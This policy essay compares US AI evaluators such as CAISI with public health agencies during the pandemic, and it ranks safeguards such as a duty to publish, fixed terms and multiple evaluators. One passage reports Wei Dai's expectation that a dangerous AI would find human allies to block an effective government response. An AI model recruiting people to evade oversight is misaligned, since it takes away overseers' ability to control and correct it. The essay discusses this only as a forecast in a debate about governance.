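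A government also has less reason to take over an advisory body than an agency with legal power. CAISI's reports lack the legal force of an order signed by the CDC director, so a government that dislikes them can ignore them, keep them secret or cut CAISI's budget. A government would have more reason to take over the European AI Office, which has power over companies, but that office is harder to take over.

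| Mechanism | What made it possible in health | Whether AI evaluators meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Officials could hold back or change findings before publication | Yes, and outsiders are less likely to notice |
| Error and overclaiming | Thin evidence, demand for quick and simple advice, and a public that could see the mistakes | Partly. The evidence is thin, but few people can check it |
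| Partisan trust | A well-known agency, effects on daily life, and opposite signals from party leaders | Mostly not yet, though confidence in AI regulation already depends on who is president |
| Legal limits | Binding orders, some of them resting on old and broadly worded laws | Mostly no, though some legislators are limiting future AI rules |
| Takeover | Leaders the president could dismiss, little resistance from his voters, and willing replacements | Largely yes for CAISI, but there is less power to capture |

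### What a serious incident would change

Several of those answers assume that AI testing stays remote from ordinary life, which would no longer be true if a serious incident were followed by binding orders. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 79 percent of adults had used AI in the past month, and 34 percent had used it many times or almost every day, with similar shares in both parties. An order to withdraw the leading models for three months, or to check every user's identity, would reach most American households. Users had alternatives when the government forced Fable offline in June, but they might not if an order covered every model of similar ability. A small business that depended on one of those models would have the same kind of grievance that restaurant owners had in 2020.

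People might then blame the evaluator for an order it hadn't issued, as happened to CDC. Kessler, whose bureau handled the June ban, has already told Congress that assessing the risks was CAISI's job. After a disaster, CAISI would have to explain publicly what had happened and whether it had tested the model, probably before its staff were sure. If the publication halt were still in force, it would also have no recent reports to point to.

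The public might support an AI evaluator, at least at first. Even without a disaster, most voters thought in October 2026 that the administration and Congress weren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Trust in public health agencies was also high at the start of the pandemic, and resentment grew as the restrictions dragged on. An AI emergency might be shorter. If the government only ordered a company to fix a fault and then let the model return, resentment might have little time to build.

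### Whether governments act on warnings

AI safety researchers began drawing lessons from the pandemic almost immediately. In 2020 one of them, Victoria Krakovna, applied those lessons to a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world gradually. Paul Christiano had defined this as world economic output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Gradual change should help because governments can learn from smaller problems, respond to warning signs and agree in time that a danger is real.

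Krakovna pointed out that governments had all of these advantages in the pandemic and mostly wasted them. They had already dealt with SARS, but hadn't prepared for a related virus that spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China and mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the virus no worse than flu. She concluded that slow AI progress might not be much safer than fast progress unless institutions improved.

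Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that the subject would become politicized. He expected a dangerous AI to easily find human allies who would help block an effective response. He was also pessimistic about reform, since everyone knew that politics worked badly and nobody had found an easy fix. Six years later, his main prediction looks about half right. Officials have fought over who runs CAISI and what it may publish, and confidence in government regulation of AI rises and falls with the party in power. But Democratic and Republican voters haven't taken opposite sides on whether AI needs more regulation.

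Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was too gloomy. The pandemic had produced new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas he expected the basic causes of AI misbehavior to stay much the same as models improved. Institutions had reacted to the virus in about two months, which was too slow for an epidemic but would be fast enough if decisions about AI could take years. The aim with AI is also to prevent disaster by learning from failures in weaker systems, instead of containing it afterward.

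After others pointed out that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, such as scaling up testing, Shah conceded that his first objection, about new problems, didn't explain those failures. His point about prevention is stronger, and it is also the best argument for having evaluators at all. The point about time depends on how fast AI advances. Shah also warned that AI might never produce the sense of crisis that makes governments act quickly. The ban on Fable suggests otherwise, since officials went from a phone call to an order in about a day, but they had no way to use careful evidence at that speed.

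Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, argued in 2022 that campaigners had achieved almost nothing against gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them, even after a pandemic that had killed millions. He thought this should have been a much easier case than AI, because only a few researchers wanted to do the work, while huge commercial interests favor rapid AI development. He therefore didn't expect a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster, to make governments behave sensibly.

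Critics replied that the pandemic was only one example. Governments had acted strongly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, repaired computer systems before the year 2000, and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Soares's defenders answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these. That may be true, but it changes the argument, which would then depend mostly on the difficulty of AI and very little on the pandemic.

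Another reply was that major legislation often takes campaigners six to ten years, so Soares had given up too early. Events have partly supported this. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered restrictions on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. His supporters widely blamed such research for the virus, and in the same months his administration was dismantling the CDC's vaccine committee. A warning can evidently produce the policy its advocates wanted while also damaging the agencies needed to carry it out.

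*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay written in reply to this kind of pessimism, argues that the pandemic is the wrong comparison because people regard a virus as natural, whereas they could blame a company for an AI disaster. It instead uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which wasn't conclusively linked to any deaths but, the essay says, led to regulation that made new American reactors uneconomic. This overstates the accident's effect, since orders for new reactors had already collapsed by then. But the essay is right about the difference in blame, which suggests that the public would be angry at the developer before the evaluator.

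That holds only if people agree on what happened. One commenter on the essay imagined a nuclear explosion that some experts attribute to an AI, others to human hackers and others to badly guarded weapons. A year later the evidence points to AI, but the public has lost interest. Each party could choose the explanation that suited it, and people who already distrusted the government would give little weight to the evaluator's opinion. The CDC would probably have been in a similar position if scientists had disagreed about whether the virus existed.

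### Experts and overreach

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen, in a column that the Star Tribune reprinted, warned against "trusting the wrong experts" on AI, as he thought America had done on COVID-19. He argued that public health officials had put safety first and neglected the harm their advice could do. AI scientists who called for a pause, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, seemed to him to be doing the same. Cowen wanted an analysis that also counted the diseases AI might cure and the danger of letting China get ahead. He also argued that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on how society will cope with it.

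Cowen's history is too simple, because politicians repeatedly overruled the CDC in 2020 and elected officials ordered the closures. But Macedo and Lee later made much the same complaint about neglected costs, and they had good evidence for it. On AI, his argument is stronger against scientists who demand a pause than against evaluators. An institute that reports how much a model helps with a cyberattack leaves others to weigh that risk against the model's benefits. Cowen's criticism would apply if the institute declared a model too dangerous to release, because that judgment depends on what people would lose without the model.

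Cowen also complained that the AI debate rested on prior beliefs and had nothing like the studies economists use to argue about the minimum wage. Good testing is one of the few ways to supply that evidence. In *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), an excerpt on his blog Marginal Revolution, he observed that national security specialists weren't resigning in alarm over AI. That point has dated, since by 2026 the NSA was pressing for emergency controls on Anthropic's Mythos.

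Critics of lockdowns go further and distrust any strong government role. Bate wrote *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* for the Brownstone Institute, which opponents of pandemic restrictions founded in 2021. He argues that governments met an uncertain threat with extreme measures, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes. In his view, a private company that errs can be held liable or lose business to competitors, but a government acting to prevent a catastrophe can always claim that things would otherwise have been worse. He thinks that only governments could restrain dangerous AI, but that they have shown they can't be trusted with the power to do so. He fears that an AI emergency would lead to permanent control over computing and research.

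The June ban supports part of his case, because officials acted in great haste and kept their evidence from the public. His claim that governments seldom give up emergency powers is weaker. American states dropped their lockdowns, and many then restricted the powers behind them. Denmark lifted its measures twice, and the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on both Anthropic models within weeks. Liability is also a poor safeguard against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, or one that nobody can trace to a particular model.

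Bate's argument is about emergency powers, and an adviser that tests models in ordinary times has no such powers. If anything, his worry is a reason to do more of that testing early. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers who are skeptical of drastic controls on AI, warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that policymakers who don't invest in society's defenses now may later have to take more onerous and less effective measures. South Korea's experience fits this warning, since it prepared for quick testing after MERS and got through 2020 without a national lockdown.

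## Safeguards proposed for AI evaluators, tested against the health record

No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary who disliked it could close it. Its staff were also at risk of losing their jobs in early 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. On the first day of Trump's second term, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay that argued for keeping the institute, virtually everyone there was on probation. The office later clarified that it wasn't ordering dismissals, and the institute survived.

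### A law and a larger budget

Several members of Congress want to reduce that risk through codification, which means writing a body's existence, duties and budget into statute. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would establish the center within NIST for five years and authorize $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026. The director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center would have no regulatory power.

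Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in June 2026, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. A House rule capped the amount at $20 million, according to Transformer.

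Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already proposed the larger sum in a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would authorize $100 million a year for three years and let the center charge fees to large AI companies and to the private auditors it licensed. But the draft would override many state AI laws. Transformer reports that most Democrats found this part too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the draft's rules on audits and transparency as a separate bill.

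None of this had become law by early December. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes Senate negotiations over a bipartisan AI safety bill in September. CBS News published *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) the same month. After the midterm elections, one technology coalition looked to the new Congress, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. On December 2, Arnold and Amdur (2026) were still urging Congress to act in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

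Establishing a body in statute does more to protect its existence than its independent judgment. British ministers could abolish Public Health England without an act of Parliament, so a statute would have slowed them down. But the statute governing the US Preventive Services Task Force calls for independent members, and Kennedy could still remove and appoint them. A large budget did not prevent CDC from losing about a third of its staff, even though that budget was far larger than any proposed for an AI evaluator.

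More money would help with a different problem, error. CDC's first coronavirus test failed partly because the laboratory behind it was too small for the job. CAISI has better technical staff than that comparison suggests, but a center with $10 million a year could easily be short of people in an emergency. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, proposes a much bigger center that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. It would include computers secure enough to hold companies' most valuable models. Some tests need direct access to a model's internal workings, and companies won't provide that access if a foreign government could steal the model.

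Most of the statutory provisions that restrained Kennedy's officials in 2025 and 2026 let outsiders challenge officials' decisions. Moderna could insist on a review of its flu vaccine, and pediatricians could sue over an unbalanced committee. The House bill gives outsiders almost no such rights.

### Moving the center out of NIST

The Great American AI Act would take the center out of NIST but leave it in the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only let the commerce secretary study such a move. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered putting the center in another department, such as Energy, Defense or State. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth may conflict with telling companies that their products are dangerous. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and long experience with national security work.

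South Korea upgraded its disease control center to a separate agency in 2020. The change went well, but the center was already popular and the government wanted to strengthen it. Britain's reorganization the same year achieved much less.

Moving CAISI out of NIST wouldn't address the 2026 publication halt, which came from above NIST. The White House would have had about as much influence over an office in the Energy Department. Moving the center elsewhere within Commerce could make things worse by removing a layer of scientific management between the testers and a political appointee.

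### A duty to publish

Neither bill would require the center to publish its assessments of particular models. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "may" publish them, so an official who wanted to withhold an assessment would only have to persuade or replace the director. The Great American AI Act requires periodic reports, but these would summarize auditors' findings in aggregate, with redactions for trade secrets, national security and public safety.

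A stronger rule could require the center to publish its methods and main conclusions by a deadline, say 60 days after a model's release. Details that could help an attacker would go in a classified annex for Congress and the security agencies. Congress already uses this arrangement for many military and intelligence reports. Senator Budd's request that CAISI publish "to the extent possible" has a similar aim, but it would be easy to evade without a deadline.

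The record of health agencies is good evidence for a duty to publish. In 2020 the FDA overcame White House resistance to its vaccine standards by publishing them, whereas secrecy in Britain and Germany hid which decisions were political.

Publication works as a safeguard only while the people writing the reports are free to write what they find. CDC kept publishing on its website in 2025, but what it published included Kennedy's view of vaccines and autism. Another problem is that both bills forbid the center to disclose information a company has provided unless the company consents. Companies won't share trade secrets without some such promise, but if a court read "information" to include the results of tests on a company's model, the company could veto an unfavorable report. A publication duty would have to exclude test results from that promise.

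### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Brazil's drug regulator, Anvisa, defied the country's president, who couldn't dismiss its directors during their fixed terms. Neither House bill gives CAISI's director a fixed term or any protection from dismissal, and the Supreme Court has made both harder to provide.

On June 29, 2026, the Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* 6–3. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, a president could remove commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that, because the Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single president, the president must be able to remove at will anyone who uses part of it.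 The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Court considers all of these to be executive power. It therefore struck down the protection and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

An institute that only tests and advises might escape this ruling. The Court said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", and voluntary testing hardly fits that description. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, although Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve. The Court also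 left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head, from dismissal. CAISI's director is probably an inferior officer or an ordinary employee. Congress could reasonably give the director a five-year term with this protection and see whether it survives a lawsuit.

The case for protecting the center's director from removal weakens as the center gains authority. Under the Great American AI Act, the director would license auditors, write regulations and refer violations to the attorney general. These powers look executive by the Court's definition. Congress may have to choose between a director with authority over companies and one whom the president can't fire.

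The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to limit a president's influence over an agency, and several have precedents in public health. Senate confirmation didn't prevent the removal of CDC director Susan Monarez, though senators did influence the choice of her successor. A quorum rule stops a depleted board from acting, as it stopped ACIP in 2026, which would help a president who wanted to keep an evaluator quiet. Procedural requirements have worked better. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose them, and a requirement that committees be balanced was enough for a judge to block Kennedy's appointees, at least until the appeal is decided.

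### Written rules against interference

The 11 experts GAO convened in 2023 proposed more modest safeguards. They said an agency should have a written policy that prohibits political interference and openly explains how it handles allegations. It should also train staff to use the policy and get independent scientific recommendations from advisory committees. At the time, HHS was already drafting a policy with a reporting procedure and had an interim official in charge of scientific integrity.

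These rules would have been useful in 2020, when some employees who saw possible interference didn't know how to report it. They did little in 2025. CDC's policy against interference was less than a year old when Kennedy's committee began rewriting vaccine recommendations, and employees' complaints ultimately went to Kennedy's own department. FDA's advisory committee was valuable in 2020, but the replacement of ACIP shows how quickly a secretary can remake such a committee.

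CAISI should still have such a policy, because it is inexpensive and written complaints leave a record for investigators. It would work better if staff could send complaints to GAO, which answers to Congress. The policy should also require officials to put in writing arrangements like the informal reporting to the White House that the Associated Press described in November.

Job protection for the people who write the reports may matter more than job protection for the director. In 2020, career editors kept most political changes out of CDC's weekly bulletin. A statute could give CAISI's senior scientists the final say over the text of an assessment. *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves some doubt even about civil servants' protections, but they are more legally secure than a director's.

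### Keeping testing apart from decisions

Trump's June executive order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for how capable at hacking a model must be to count as dangerous and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency could then catch its errors. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers are nonprofit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and experts in hacking, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper concedes that the extra step would take time, which matters when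 the government has at most 30 days with a model before release.

The research centers depend on the Defense Department, which could pressure them as a company pressures its auditor. But separating the two jobs makes it easier to see who is responsible for what. When CDC's director overruled ACIP on boosters in 2021, critics knew whom to blame. After the June ban on Anthropic's models, by contrast, the public couldn't tell how much CAISI's tests had influenced the decision. A decision to restrict a model should come with a published statement of what the testers found and why the official agreed or disagreed.

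The FDA's experience in 2020 is the main evidence against separating evaluation from decision-making, because it suggests that evaluators who only advise are easier to ignore. The agency's power to decide helped it resist political pressure over vaccines, while the CDC's scientists, who mostly advised, lost control of their guidance.

The House bills would widen the gap. Under both, if a company gives the center information, no government may use it to regulate the company's related activities. This encourages companies to cooperate, but it might also force officials considering a ban to ignore the best available evidence.

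### Spreading evaluation over several bodies

Having more than one evaluator helps if one is silenced. The Great American AI Act would create a system of private auditors. CAISI's director would license them and check that they were independent of the AI industry. AI companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire an auditor within a year and undergo an audit every six months. Auditors would see unredacted records and report to the director. If they learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, they would have to report it within seven days. Companies wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

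The obvious weakness is that each company would choose and pay its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to fix this with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. The paper cites *Slaughter* as a reason to rely on private bodies, since independent agencies will no longer be very independent. That makes sense, but a politically controlled clearinghouse could assign audits to friendly firms. Under the House draft, a director who can revoke licenses would have similar power over auditors.

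Doctors' groups and states replaced much of the CDC's vaccine advice after Kennedy remade the agency, but they could rely on decades of published research. An outside AI evaluator needs access to a model held only by its developer, and a voluntary scheme can't guarantee that access.

Foreign institutes are harder for an American president to control. A British trial was among the reasons FDA withdrew its authorization of hydroxychloroquine in June 2020. UK AISI already tests leading American models, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISI share information and exchange staff with institutes outside hostile countries. But British testers depend on American companies and, indirectly, on Washington. On its face, the June order requiring a license for Anthropic's models covered UK AISI's staff too.

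### How evaluators should behave

Evaluators can protect themselves in part by keeping a narrow focus. Hyperdimensional argues that the Biden administration made "AI safety" polarizing by stretching it to cover bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic risks. As a result, many people in Washington thought the institute was trying to make AI "woke", although it had published nothing of the sort. If evaluators focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, neither party has much reason to object, and other agencies can work on bias.

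Evaluators should also brief both parties and avoid relying on one party's politicians to announce their findings. In the seven-country experiment by Flores and colleagues, pandemic policies won broader support when a coalition of both sides proposed them. Briefings for both parties would have an audience in Congress, where seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on AI safety were Republicans (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But support from both parties can fade, as it did for the CDC.

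The evidence for stating uncertainty is stronger. Vaccine experiments by Petersen and colleagues and by Batteux and colleagues suggest that openness helps preserve trust. An institute could report, for example, that a model helped beginners with a third of the steps in a dangerous procedure, that the sample was small, and that nobody knows how well the result predicts success in a real laboratory.

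An AI evaluator should usually only measure how dangerous a model is, and elected officials should decide whether that danger is worth accepting for the sake of medical research. The Great American AI Act instead defines acceptable safety as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risks, and would have private auditors judge whether a company achieves it. The auditors would then be making a political decision and presenting it as a technical finding. Congress could set the threshold itself and have the auditors measure whether companies meet it.

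### What independence costs

Chief Justice Roberts's argument for presidential control deserves an answer. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes him as writing that the power to remove officials keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". An evaluator that nobody can dismiss might be wrong for years. Sweden's independent health agency shaped a pandemic response that the government's own commission found too slow.

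This argument is strong for bodies that give orders but weak for those that only report findings. If CAISI exaggerates a danger, elected officials can disregard the finding and say why. Outside review is also a better way than dismissal to correct scientific mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for an enlarged center includes a GAO review after three years and a National Academies study of the center's technical rigor.

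Independence can also leave an evaluator without influence. The same plan would make the director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to contribute to the daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings. That would have helped in June, when CAISI's director missed important conversations. But presidents want advisers they trust, and a director who hopes to keep access to the president has a reason to soften bad news. CDC's director had a seat on the White House task force in 2020, but that didn't stop officials there from rewriting his agency's guidance.

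If there are several evaluators, they will sometimes disagree in public. Companies will quote whichever report is most favorable to them, and party leaders may each endorse the one they prefer, as happened with vaccine schedules in 2026. Publishing the methods would at least let specialists work out why two results differ. Having a single evaluator avoids this confusion, but then nobody may notice when it is wrong or under pressure.

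### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the proposals from most to least supported by the experience of health agencies, regardless of how easily Congress could adopt them.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty to publish findings | FDA's vaccine standards in 2020, and the harm secrecy did in Britain and Germany | Captured agencies publish too |
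| 2 | Fixed terms with protection from dismissal | Anvisa's approval of vaccines its president opposed | Essentially one case, and perhaps unconstitutional in the United States |
| 3 | Several evaluators | Doctors and states replaced much of CDC's vaccine advice | AI testers need companies' permission |
| 4 | Stating uncertainty and leaving value judgments to politicians | Experiments on vaccine messages | Can't stop a takeover |
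| 5 | Separating testing from decisions | ACIP and CDC's director in 2021 | FDA resisted pressure partly because it could decide |
| 6 | Codification and a larger budget | Legal duties restrained FDA's leaders, and CDC's test laboratory was too small | CDC's size and legal powers didn't protect it |
| 7 | Cross-party framing | Coalitions won broader support in an experiment | CDC had support from both parties and lost it |
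| 8 | Written rules against interference | Employees in 2020 didn't know how to report it | CDC had such rules in 2025 |
| 9 | A different parent body | South Korea's stronger agency | The same president would control it |
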